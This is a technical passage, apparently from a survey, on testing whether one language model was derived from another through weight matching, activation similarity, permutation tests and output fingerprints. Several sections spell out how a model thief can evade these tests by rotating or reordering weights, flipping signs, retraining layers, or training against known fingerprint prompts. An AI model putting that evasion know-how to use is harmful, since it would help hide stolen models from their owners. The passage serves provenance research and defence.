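In a model with *n* = 896, the factor *n*! is so large that the bound falls below 1 only when *c* exceeds about 102. At *c* = 325.9, the bound is around 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰.

In an experiment on replacing a model's tokenizer, Zhang and Goldstein discarded Qwen2.5-0.5B's embeddings and trained the model with a different tokenizer and new embeddings that started at zero. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, *c* was 94.5 and the match was not significant. After 4.8 billion, MDIR paired all 896 coordinates correctly. The rest of the network still used the old coordinates, so training had to fit the new embeddings to them.

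Such tiny p-values are only as reliable as the assumption about *U*. Zhang and Goldstein tested this assumption by training four small models, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched clearly even when trained on different data, while models that shared only their data did not match significantly. Four models are too few to confirm a probability like 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰, but no sensible decision depends on one that small. On LeaFBench, MDIR classified every pair correctly, and any threshold from 0.001 down to 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ would have given the same result. Zhu and colleagues instead obtain exact p-values from the randomness of the starting weights.

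MDIR can also show how a developer assembled a model. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers and comes from Mistral 7B, which has 32. By comparing value matrices, MDIR found that SOLAR contains Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24, as SOLAR's technical report says. However, MDIR does not show which two of three related models are closest, so it cannot reconstruct a family tree.

### Comparing internal activity

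Activation-based methods run both models on the same prompts and record each model's internal vectors. Parameter symmetries can only rotate or rescale the residual stream. A measure that ignores rotation and scale therefore needs no matching, and it can compare models of different widths.

REEF does this with CKA, usually on 200 prompts and the vectors at the 18th layer. One of the two causes of its false alarms is chance similarity. With 200 prompts, Tang and colleagues found a CKA of 0.976 between random vectors with 8,192 entries, but only 0.001 with the unbiased version of CKA.

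The other cause is that trained models do resemble each other. Tang and colleagues applied unbiased CKA to seven models with no known derivation between them, and every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. With random weights in the same seven designs, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training accounts for much of the similarity. REEF treats scores of 0.5 or more as a sign of common origin, and in a larger test it flagged all 672 unrelated pairs. Even with unbiased CKA, Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

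REEF's similarity score also depends on the choice of prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that REEF gave Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Mistral 7B a similarity of 0.20 on one set of prompts and 0.68 on another. An accuser could try several sets and report only the highest score.

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) borrows a technique from brain imaging. It finds 64 groups of units in each model that tend to be active together, and tracks each group's average activity from token to token. It then correlates every group in one model with every group in the other and reports the highest of the 4,096 correlations. Mistral 7B and SOLAR scored 0.57 despite their different depths, while REEF's measure gave them only 0.32. Llama 2 7B scored 0.30 and 0.21 with two independently trained models of the same design.

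Liu and colleagues regard correlations above 0.5 as strong. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.54 with Qwen2.5-3B and 0.58 with Qwen1.5-7B, about the same as the score between Mistral and SOLAR. The Qwen models come from one company, but the paper does not show that any of them inherited another's weights. Similar data and training methods could explain these scores, so a high FNF score may indicate only that two models share a developer.

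Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, records how much each layer changes the vectors and ignores their directions. If a layer adds a correction of length 2 to a vector of length 10, its relative change is 0.2. For each prompt and layer, TrFP records this relative change, its difference from the previous layer's value, and how far the vector has moved from its starting point. It subtracts the average over all prompts to leave only the differences between prompts, and compares layers at the same relative depth.

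TrFP separated all 98 related pairs from the 672 unrelated ones, with average scores of 0.89 for related pairs and 0.25 for unrelated pairs. Llemma's TrFP similarity to Llama 2 7B was 0.9995, although ICS had dropped to 0.016. These results are promising, but the models come from only seven families, so the 672 unrelated pairs cover just 21 combinations of families and provide much less evidence than 672 independent trials would.

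For models that handle images as well as text, Huang and colleagues compare how strongly text tokens draw on image tokens in each layer. Their method, AttnPrint, detected derived models with an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.978 for HuRef. It gave Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B a similarity of 0.65, while HuRef gave them 0.97. A low AttnPrint score helps show that two developers combined text and images in their own ways, but it does not rule out a shared language model.

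### What the suspect must have kept

Every method depends on some feature that the suspect's developer has left alone.

| Method | What it compares | What the suspect must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| HuRef (PCS) | All the weights directly | Order and coordinates of the weights |
| HuRef (ICS) | Products of weights and token embeddings | The relation between chosen tokens and the weights |
| GhostSpec | Singular values of attention products | The largest singular values and the order of the layers |
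| SELF | Singular values and eigenvalues of query–key products | The first eight layers |
| AWM | Query and key matrices after matching | About 100 shared tokens; residual coordinates, apart from order, sign and overall scale |
| MDIR | Embeddings, then other matrices | Shared tokens; residual coordinates, apart from order and overall scale |
| REEF | Internal vectors at one layer | Similar responses to the prompts at that layer |
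| FNF | Activity of groups of units | At least one group with a similar pattern of activity |
| TrFP | Size of each layer's changes | How these changes vary between prompts |

A thief can apply exact symmetries without hurting the model's performance. Zhang and colleagues tested SELF on OPT-1.3B, a model without rotary encoding, by reordering the residual stream and changing the coordinates inside the heads. Neither change moved SELF's distance by more than 0.03. A general rotation of the residual stream is harder for MDIR's embedding step, because *U* would then resemble the thief's rotation rather than a reordering. An investigator could still notice that *EU*ᵀ fits *E*′ almost perfectly, which would not happen with unrelated embeddings.

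Cruder changes damage the model before they hide its origin. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B until the noise was as large as the embeddings themselves. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would give, but *c* was still 99% of its maximum. Similarly, when pruning had badly damaged the predictions of Llama 2 7B, SELF's distance was still below the threshold.

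A thief who knows the method can also train the model to change its fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B's SELF fingerprint match Qwen2.5-7B's. The model's perplexity on one set of texts rose to 4,071, but its fingerprint was still at a distance of about 53 from Qwen's and only 6 from Llama 2's. Tang and colleagues attacked TrFP in the same way, and the similarity fell almost to −1 on prompts that the attacker knew. It stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret prompts, so TrFP's resistance to this attack depends on keeping them secret. Secrecy makes it harder for the accused developer to check that the owner did not choose the prompts to produce a match. A neutral examiner could protect both sides by picking the prompts and running both models.

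An investigator with both sets of weights has good reason to use more than one method, because the methods have different weaknesses. AWM does not undo a general rotation of the residual stream or separate rescalings of query and key coordinates, but both cancel in the products that GhostSpec and SELF use once the gains have been multiplied into the matrices. However, SELF's scores for related and unrelated models came as close as 23.3 and 34.5, so AWM usually gives much clearer results when the thief has only reordered the coordinates.

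## Testing whether two models share a random starting point

Random initialization puts a network's hidden units in an arbitrary order, and ordinary training preserves that order. So a fine-tuned model has its units in the same order as its source, whereas two models with separate random starts agree on the order only by chance. Zhu and colleagues use this to test whether two models are independent. The test doesn't require a baseline of unrelated models, because the symmetry that lets a thief reorder units also lets researchers calculate how often two orders would agree by chance.

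### The argument

Let π be a reordering of the hidden units in a feed-forward layer. The argument has two premises about how a developer made the first model, θ₁ = *A*(θ⁰):

1. Every order of the units is equally likely at the start. Initialization draws each unit's weights from the same distribution, so πθ⁰ was as likely a starting point as θ⁰.
2. Training ignores the order. Reordering the starting weights and then training gives the same model as training first and reordering afterwards, so *A*(πθ⁰) = π*A*(θ⁰).

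Together, these premises imply that training was as likely to produce πθ₁ as θ₁. The model and its reordered copies are therefore exchangeable, meaning that the real one is statistically indistinguishable from the copies. If the second model, θ₂, is independent of θ₁, it should resemble θ₁ no more than it resembles the copies, except by chance. If it resembles θ₁ more than chance can explain, the two models are not independent.

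One step of gradient descent shows why training ignores the order. Reordering the units doesn't change the loss *L*, so the gradient at the reordered weights is the original gradient in the new order. With a learning rate of η,

πθ − η∇*L*(πθ) = π(θ − η∇*L*(θ))

The right-hand side is the reordered result of an ordinary step. The same holds for every later step and for Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts each weight according to that weight's own past gradients.

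Suppose two models have four hidden units each, and every unit is most similar to the unit in the same position in the other model. There are 4! = 24 possible orders, so the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 24. With ten units, it would be 1 in 3.6 million, and each feed-forward layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units.

### The permutation test

The basic test works with any measure of similarity φ, such as the distance between the two models' weights with a minus sign. The investigator calculates φ(θ₁, θ₂), makes *T* randomly reordered copies of θ₁, and calculates the similarity between each copy and θ₂. The p-value is

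*p* = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to θ₂ as θ₁ is) / (*T* + 1)

with ties broken at random. If the models are independent, the real θ₁ is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so *p* is equally likely to be 1/(*T* + 1), 2/(*T* + 1) and so on up to 1. (The paper's printed pseudocode can return 0, but its theorem puts the minimum at 1/(*T* + 1).) A poor choice of φ makes the test miss related models but cannot increase its false-positive rate.

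The theorem makes no assumptions about how the suspect's developer trained θ₂, so an owner who knows how θ₁ was produced can trust the false-positive rate without trusting that developer.

However, the basic test is slow. With 99 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, and getting it down to one in a million would take about a million comparisons of all the weights.

### From a matching to a p-value

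A faster version uses unit matching, which here pairs units by the cosine similarity of their rows of *U*. Let π(*i*) be the unit paired with unit *i*. In a derived model, π(*i*) should often equal *i*. If the models are independent, all *h*! pairings are equally likely, because reordering the first model's units reorders the pairing in the same way. The investigator therefore knows the chance distribution in advance and needs no copies.

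Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order:

*r* = 1 − 6·Σᵢ(π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

The quantity *t* = *r*·√((*h* − 2)/(1 − *r*²)) then approximately follows Student's *t*-distribution with *h* − 2 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is the chance of a larger *t*.

For example, suppose that each model has five units and the pairing is (1, 2, 3, 5, 4). The squared differences add up to 2, so *r* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 and *t* = 3.58, which gives an approximate p-value of 0.019. The exact p-value is 0.042, because 5 of the 120 possible pairings have a correlation of at least 0.9. The approximation is poor for five units but very good for thousands, except at extremely small p-values, whose exact size hardly matters.

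Because a layer has thousands of units, the test can detect even a faint trace of the original order. If 5% of the 11,008 units in a layer still matched their counterparts and the rest matched at random, *r* would be about 0.05 and the p-value would be less than one in ten million.

Zhu and colleagues also run a version that matches the units by their activity on random tokens instead of their weights.

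Both versions give one p-value per block, and Fisher's method combines them. It calculates −2·Σ log *p* over all *L* blocks and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom. If each of 32 blocks had a p-value of 0.1, which is unremarkable alone, the combined p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The method requires independent p-values, and these are independent because reordering the units in one block does not affect any other block. The layers in the comparison of Pangu and Qwen were not independent in this way, because they shared trends.

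### When the premises fail

Dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each step, violates the second premise as stated. If dropout switches off unit 5 in the first step, moving that unit's starting weights to position 900 changes which weights the step updates. But dropout is equally likely to switch off any unit. Zhu and colleagues prove that the test remains valid if reordering before training gives the same distribution of models as reordering afterwards, even if the resulting models differ. They add that developers of language models have mostly stopped using dropout.

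A training method that treats positions differently, such as one whose learning rate depends on a unit's number, would be a more serious problem. Sorting could also cause false matches. If two developers each sorted their hidden units by average weight after training, units with high averages would be in similar positions in both models, and the test could wrongly flag independent models as sharing a starting point. This would not happen if the units of at least one model were in random order.

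A thief can exploit the order of the units much more easily, because reordering a stolen model's units after fine-tuning makes the exact test's p-value look like that of an unrelated model. A high p-value therefore does not rule out a shared starting point, although a low one is strong evidence of it.

Reordering does not defeat the score of Thakur and Khoury, because the matrix products it compares stay the same in any order. They compute a p-value by ranking the suspect's score among those of *n* independently trained models, so it cannot fall below 1/(*n* + 1). Their case study included seven unrelated models with the Llama 2 architecture, so the lowest possible p-value from those models would be 1/8. Adding fine-tuned versions of those seven would not lower this limit, because models with a common ancestor do not count as separate samples. Independent models of the right shape are scarce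 and much harder to obtain than reordered copies.

### Results

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. The models shared starting weights in 69 pairs and did not in the other 141. The basic test with 99 copies gave all 69 related pairs a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible. Both matching versions gave them p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic represents at full precision. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts.

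The related pairs included Llama 2 7B and Llemma, even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. That training had reduced HuRef's invariant score to almost zero. Comparing the models' outputs was also unreliable, because CodeLlama's outputs differed more from Llama 2's than some independent models' outputs did.

The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B, again with a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Two other models of the same design, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2 70B. The test doesn't show which model was derived from the other, but the release dates do, because Llama 2 was already public when Miqu appeared.

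Models trained with the same recipe are the hardest test of the false-positive rate. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The exact tests never flagged the pair, and their lowest p-value was 0.06. The last comparison came after 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of a full training run, but the proof applies to training of any length.

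### A test for disguised copies

Zhu and colleagues designed their robust test to catch a thief who reorders the hidden units. Each hidden unit in a gated layer has a row in *G* and a row in *U*, and they conjecture that a thief who moves one row must move the other to keep the model's outputs the same. The test therefore matches the units twice, once by the activity that *G* produces and once by the activity that *U* produces. It then calculates Spearman's correlation between the two pairings, instead of comparing one pairing with the original order.

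Suppose a thief reorders three units from 1, 2, 3 to 2, 3, 1. The source's unit 1 is now in position 3, its unit 2 in position 1 and its unit 3 in position 2, so both pairings are (3, 1, 2). The pairings have a correlation of 1 with each other, although each has a correlation of −0.5 with the original order.

The table shows p-values for several comparisons with Llama 2 7B. Zhu and colleagues made the disguised models by changing the weights in ways that keep the outputs the same, including rotating the residual stream and changing the RMSNorm gains. "Near 0" means below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

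| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relation | Exact test, weights | Exact test, activity | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama 7B | Independent | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.049 |
| AmberChat | Independent | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| OpenLLaMA | Independent | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Derived | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Disguised Llama 2 7B | Copied | 0.52 | 0.32 | Near 0 |
| Disguised Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Derived | 0.69 | 0.86 | Near 0 |

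The same disguise lowered HuRef's invariants from about 1 to about 0.1, within the range of the unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues also tried to find and undo the thief's rotation, but their method also found rotations that aligned independent models.

The robust test's p-values are not proven to be valid. The exact test relies on the fact that all pairings are equally likely between independent models. The robust test relies on the *G* and *U* pairings being unrelated, which nothing guarantees. If units that respond strongly through *G* also tended to respond strongly through *U*, the two pairings could agree a little even between independent models. The values for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. That supports treating a value of 0.05 as an ordinary p-value, but 141 pairs are too few to show how often independent models would score below one in a million.

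The published version also seems vulnerable to a sign change. A thief can multiply every row of *U* by −1 and every column of *D* by −1 without changing the outputs. True partners would then have opposite activity in *U*, so matching by highest cosine similarity would avoid pairing them. Ignoring the sign of the similarity should fix this.

A more determined thief might retrain parts of the model. Zhu and colleagues simulated this with Vicuna 7B v1.5, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. They replaced one feed-forward layer with a randomly initialized one and trained it for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers and compared each new layer with the corresponding one in Llama 2. For 31 of them, the p-value was between 10⁻⁶¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Layer 31 had the weakest result, about 10⁻²⁶, but its retraining had failed, with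 an error of 2.3 compared with 0.012 or less for the others. The experiment did not test retraining all the layers together.

The robust test also works on models without gated layers. The investigator trains a gated layer to imitate each model's ordinary feed-forward layer, then compares the two gated layers. The test gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and the first GPT.

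### Tracing individual layers

The robust test can compare layers of different widths, so it can show which parts of one model came from another. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B with each of the 28 blocks of Llama 3.2 3B and counted a p-value below 10⁻⁴ as a match. Chance alone would produce about 0.09 matches in these 896 comparisons. They found 28, one for every block of the smaller model, in the same order as in the larger one. The unmatched blocks in the larger model were 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta seems to have removed every sixth block, starting with the eleventh.

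Within the first block, the 8,192 surviving hidden units came from all over the original 14,336. Meta had not simply kept the first 8,192.

The result for Llama 3.2 1B was less complete, with sources found for all of its 16 blocks except 12, 13 and 14. Blocks 7 to 11 came from every third block of the larger model, from 9 to 21, so the missing sources are probably blocks 24, 27 and 30. Nvidia had pruned Llama 3.1 8B to 16 blocks, and the test matched these to the original model's first 15 blocks and its last one.

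The exact test can also compare single matrices. In the first block of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, the query matrix matched Mistral 7B's with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰, which suggests that the attention layer came from Mistral. The origin of the feed-forward layer is unclear, because its matrix *D* also matched (p = 6 × 10⁻⁸⁰) but *G* and *U* showed no evidence of a match (p = 0.52 and 0.72).

### Why the exact test cannot detect distillation

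A student that learns only from its teacher's outputs learns nothing about the order of the teacher's hidden units, because the outputs are the same in any order. Write the student's weights as

θ₂ = *S*(*f*(·; θ₁), θ₂⁰)

where *f*(·; θ₁) is the teacher's function, θ₂⁰ is the student's own random start and *S* is the student's training. For any reordering π, *f*(·; πθ₁) = *f*(·; θ₁), so a reordered teacher would have produced exactly the same student. Since πθ₁ was as likely a teacher as θ₁, the pair (πθ₁, θ₂) is as likely as the pair (θ₁, θ₂).

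That is enough to make the exact test's p-value uniform. At a threshold of 0.05, the test flags 5% of distilled students, the same share as for models with no connection to the teacher. This holds regardless of how well the student imitates the teacher or how much text it learns from. The student depends on the teacher in the everyday sense, but this test can't detect that kind of dependence.

The argument doesn't apply if the student receives something that depends on the order of the teacher's units. Some developers train a student to reproduce its teacher's internal activity as well as its outputs, which could reveal that order. It also doesn't apply if the student starts from its teacher's weights, because the test could then detect the inherited weights.

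This argument does not cover the robust test, which does not use the original order. In the retraining experiment, each new layer started from fresh random weights and learned only from the old layer's outputs, which amounts to distilling a single layer. The robust test flagged this every time, so its result can reflect what a layer has learned as well as where its weights started. Ordinary distillation probably leaves a much weaker resemblance, because the student has no access to the teacher's individual layers, but Zhu and colleagues do not report a test on students with fresh weights.

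### Other traces of the starting weights

The argument from reordering extends to other symmetries if both premises hold for them. Zhang and Goldstein apply it to rotations of the residual stream. Rotating the stream does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction and does not push the model to rotate away from where it began. Their method, MDIR, can therefore treat the rotation between two models as evidence about their starting points.

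This is exact for plain gradient descent and for Muon, a newer training algorithm, but only approximate for Adam. Adam's first step has about the same size in every coordinate whose gradient is not zero. If the gradient is (1, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (0.71, 0.71) and the step to (1, 1), which is 1.4 times as long. Reordering the coordinates doesn't change the step's length, so Zhu's version of the argument also holds exactly for models trained with Adam.

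A different kind of trace appears in how a model responds to meaningless input. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that untrained language models already prefer certain tokens, and that the preferred tokens depend on the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights. With one seed, the model predicted token 23,062 most often, 6% of the time. With another, it predicted token 20,694 most often, 10% of the time. If it had chosen evenly from its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each would have come up 0.002% of the time.

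Li and colleagues trace the bias to the curve σ in the feed-forward layers. GELU, the curve in GPT-2, gives large positive values but only small negative ones, so its average over random inputs is positive. The layer's output matrix turns these averages into a vector that is the same for every input and depends only on the random weights. An untrained attention layer then roughly averages its input tokens, which cancels many of their differences but leaves the shared vector. The effect was much weaker in a small Llama-style model, whose favourite token never exceeded 0.09%. This may be because a gated layer multiplies σ(*Gx*) by *Ux*, which is negative as often as positive, so the average is close to zero.

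Training hides most of this bias. The SeedPrints test looks for what remains by feeding the same random inputs to both models and selecting the output coordinates with unusually low averages in both. For each selected coordinate, it calculates Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often the two models rank a pair of inputs in the same order. It flags the models if these correlations are significantly higher than those between matrices of random numbers.

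Tong and colleagues found that the remaining signal is tiny, with a correlation of about 0.006 between a trained model and its own starting point, which means the two agree on 50.3% of input pairs. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone would make the correlation for a single coordinate vary by about 0.007. If the coordinates were independent, averaging over 50 of them would reduce this variation to about 0.0009, making a correlation of 0.006 easy to detect.

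To check that the signal comes from the seed, Tong and colleagues trained four small models from different seeds on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Each trained model matched its own starting weights, with p-values from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.007. When they compared each trained model with another model's starting weights, the p-values ranged from 0.035 to 0.96, all above their threshold of 0.01. After they trained one model further on code, the test still linked it to its source, but HuRef, REEF and the method used against Pangu did not.

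For large models, the signal fades with further training. The test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴¹ for a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on 5 million tokens, but 0.002 for CodeLlama, which was trained on a further 500 billion tokens. The matching tests gave CodeLlama a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, so an investigator who has both models' weights would learn more from those tests, unless the suspect's developer had defeated them.

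SeedPrints also has a weaker basis for its p-values, because its null hypothesis treats unrelated models as independent random noise, although trained models can resemble each other for other reasons. Li and colleagues report that correlations between independently initialized models centre on zero, but they tested models only up to 7 billion weights and have no theory of how the bias survives training. On LeaFBench, SeedPrints had an overall AUC of 0.992, but its AUC fell to 0.929 when the source was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

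A thief can evade this test too, by rotating the residual stream. The test's random inputs are vectors that take the place of token embeddings, so the rotation changes how the model processes them. Using random tokens and comparing the logits would avoid this problem.

The seed can affect the text a model writes. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers that learn to tell apart the writing of models trained on the same data. Some of these models differed only in their starting weights, while others started from identical weights and differed only in the order of the data. Data order is random in much the same way as unit order, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses it for an exact test that needs only a model's outputs.

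## Recognising a model from its outputs

Many suspect models run only as online services, where an investigator can read the replies but not the weights. Reordering or rotating a stolen model's weights does not affect tests on its replies. But models trained on similar data also behave alike, and an independent model can behave more like the source than models derived from it do.

### Independent models that look like relatives

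Zhu and colleagues compared models by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models give identical next-token probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ. By this measure, Llama 2 7B was closer to the first Llama 7B, which is independent of it, than to any of the four descendants in the comparison. The logarithm of the divergence was −11.10 for the first Llama 7B, −10.87 for the nearest descendant, Vicuna 7B v1.5, and −10.62 for another descendant, CodeLlama. Any cutoff that correctly classified the first Llama 7B as independent would therefore have classified all four descendants as independent too.

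*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, by Rohith Kuditipudi and others, measures how often two models choose the same next token after a passage from the Pile. Pythia-1.4B agreed with one of its fine-tuned versions on 77.1% of prompts. It agreed on 79.8% with Pythia-1.4B-deduped, which came from a separate training run on the Pile without its duplicate documents. Ten models from other developers agreed with Pythia-1.4B on only 49% to 65% of prompts. An investigator who used those ten as a baseline would therefore have mistaken the separate run for a copy.

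### Comparing answers to chosen questions

Recognising a model that the investigator already knows is easier than recognising its descendants. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) used only eight queries to identify which of 42 model versions an application was running, with over 95% accuracy even when the system prompt was unknown. But a thief's private fine-tune would not be among the 42. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMmap could detect models derived from Llama 3 8B. LLMmap detected 79% of the fine-tuned models and wrongly flagged 8% of unrelated ones. On quantised models it did worse than guessing, detecting 33% of the derived models and wrongly flagging 56% of unrelated ones.

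Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test for descent directly. They send random prompts without an obvious continuation to the suspect, the possible source and a set of control models, and record the first token of each reply. The similarity between suspect and source is the share of *T* prompts on which their tokens agree:

μ = (1/*T*) · (number of prompts with the same token)

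The test also calculates this share for each control model. It reports a match only if μ is significantly higher than every control's share, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The null hypothesis in this test is that the suspect resembles some control at least as much as it resembles the source, not that the suspect and the source are independent. When Kuditipudi's group applied the test to the two separate Pythia runs, they got a p-value of about 0.00001. The runs do resemble each other more than they resemble the controls, but concluding that one descended from the other would have been wrong.

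More prompts can make the test less accurate. Suppose a suspect agrees with the source on 57% of prompts and with the nearest control on 55%, only because its training data were slightly more similar to the source's than to the control's. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value is about 0.18. With 20,000, it is about 0.00003, and the test wrongly reports a match. On a benchmark of small models, Nikolić and colleagues found that going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall (the share of derived models found) from 56% to 77% but lowered precision (the share of reported matches that were correct) from 95% to 92%.

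The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, precision was 55% among general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied collection that included medical and coding models. The controls should resemble the source, so those for a coding model should be other coding models, and those for the Pythia pair should include another model trained on the Pile.

An investigator can also use fewer queries by choosing better prompts. Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 candidates for each prompt they used and kept the one on which the known models disagreed most. The most similar pair of unrelated models then agreed on 16% of prompts instead of 64%, and 500 of these prompts worked about as well as 3,000 random ones.

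### Questions built around one model

Other methods look for prompts on which the source behaves in an unusual way. LLMPrint, the method of Hu and colleagues, starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and adds a string of tokens chosen by a search algorithm. Each prompt has its own pair of tokens, with logits *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ in the source model, and the search tries to minimise

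−log *s*(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻) + α·|*z*⁺ − *z*⁻| + β·max(0, log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ) − *z*⁺)

where *s*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), the sum covers all other tokens, and α and β set the balance between the terms. The first term makes the source prefer the first token of the pair, and the second keeps the preference slight. The third makes the first token more likely than all tokens outside the pair combined. An unrelated model has little reason to share such a slight preference, while a derived model may have inherited it. Unlike a planted trigger, the prompt needs no change to the source.

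The fingerprint consists of about 300 such prompts. The investigator counts how many of the source's preferences the suspect shares and compares that count with the counts for unrelated models. If the service returns only text, the investigator sends each prompt 100 times to see which token comes up more often, for a total of about 30,000 queries.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five source models and 693 fine-tuned or quantised ones. With token probabilities, it detected between 88% and 97% of derived models, depending on the source and the kind of change, and with text alone it detected between 81% and 98%. It never flagged more than 1.5% of unrelated models. TRAP, an older method that searches for prompts to which the source gives one particular answer, flagged at least half of the unrelated models when Llama 3 8B was the source. But the unrelated models in this experiment all came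 from the other four sources, which differ widely in size and developer, so they did not include a near-twin like the second Pythia run.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compares a suspect model's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the source model. It uses questions that the source gets wrong, because good models tend to agree on the right answers. From 3,000 questions in the MMLU exam, it keeps 40. On each of these, the source confidently picks the same wrong option whatever order the options appear in, and an unrelated model usually picks a different one. With Qwen2.5-7B as the source, its instruction-tuned version gave the same answer as the source on 39 of the 40 questions, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the counts were 32 and 21.

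ZeroPrint, the method in *Reading Between the Lines*, measures how a model's replies change when someone rewords the prompt. The argument for this starts with a single unit, *Y* = *f*(*WX* + *K*), where *W* is the weight and *X* is the input. The output depends on *W* only through *f*, which can hide information, whereas the derivative with respect to *X*, *W*·*f*′(*WX* + *K*), has *W* as a direct factor. *Reading Between the Lines* proves, for one unit and to a first-order approximation, that the derivative contains more information about *W* than the output does.

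Text has no derivatives, so ZeroPrint replaces a few words in a prompt with near-synonyms and uses a separate model to turn prompts and replies into vectors. It then estimates a matrix *J* that best predicts the change in the reply from the change in the prompt, and compares the matrices of the two models. In the standard setup *J* has 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000, but each estimate uses only four reworded prompts. The data therefore leave most of *J* undetermined, and a penalty on large entries determines the rest. The theorem about single units provides little evidence of how well this works, so ZeroPrint has to be judged by its results. On LeaFBench it had an AUC of 0.720 and detected 37% of derived models at a false-positive rate of 1%. Raising the number of reworded prompts from 4 to 14 increased the AUC to 0.778.

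### How the tests fare on new models

Zhang and colleagues tested five of these methods on 770 pairs of models from seven groups; 98 of the pairs were related. The table shows their results alongside those from LeaFBench, where *Reading Between the Lines* reports them. "Detected" means the share of related pairs found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Method | AUC, LeaFBench | Detected, LeaFBench | AUC, 770 pairs | Detected, 770 pairs |
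|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.632 | 25% | 0.665 | 10% |
| Model provenance testing | Not reported | Not reported | 0.556 | 19% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.720 | 37% | 0.617 | 19% |
| LLMPrint | Not reported | Not reported | 0.516 | 7% |
| Stemma | Not reported | Not reported | 0.967 | 88% |

The results for LLMPrint and provenance testing are far below those their inventors reported, and much of the drop comes from how the experimenters formatted the prompts. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside a template that marks who is speaking, while base models receive plain text. If the investigator builds a fingerprint from plain prompts and the suspect's service wraps them in a template, the two models receive different inputs. When Zhang and colleagues used plain prompts for every model, the AUC of provenance testing rose from 0.556 to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. Stemma was still better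 at a false-positive rate of 1%, detecting 90% of related pairs against 82% for the best older method.

An investigator usually cannot remove a commercial service's template, so the lower figures may be more realistic for chat services. Stemma's AUC remained high, at 0.995, in a further experiment with different system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings. However, its inventors chose the benchmark, and the 672 unrelated pairs come from only seven groups of models.

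All these methods also depend on the suspect's developer not knowing the questions. Hu and colleagues found that an attacker who had the LLMPrint prompts and token pairs could train a model to evade detection completely, while one who knew only the general idea almost never succeeded. Stemma takes its questions from a public exam, so an attacker could train a stolen model to answer the whole exam differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions as well.

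### The subspace of possible outputs

A model's full set of next-token scores contains a more exact signature. Let *W* be the output matrix, with one row for each of *v* tokens and *d* columns, and let *h* be the last hidden vector. The logits are

ℓ = *Wh*

Every possible ℓ is a combination of the *d* columns of *W*. A model with *v* = 100,000 and *d* = 4,096 therefore produces lists of 100,000 numbers that all lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions, whatever the prompt.

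In a model with three tokens and *d* = 1, let *W* be the column (2, 1, −3). If *h* is 1, the logits are (2, 1, −3), and if *h* is −2, they are (−4, −2, 6). Every output is a multiple of (2, 1, −3). A model with the column (1, −1, 0) produces outputs on a different line, and the two models' outputs match only when all three logits are zero.

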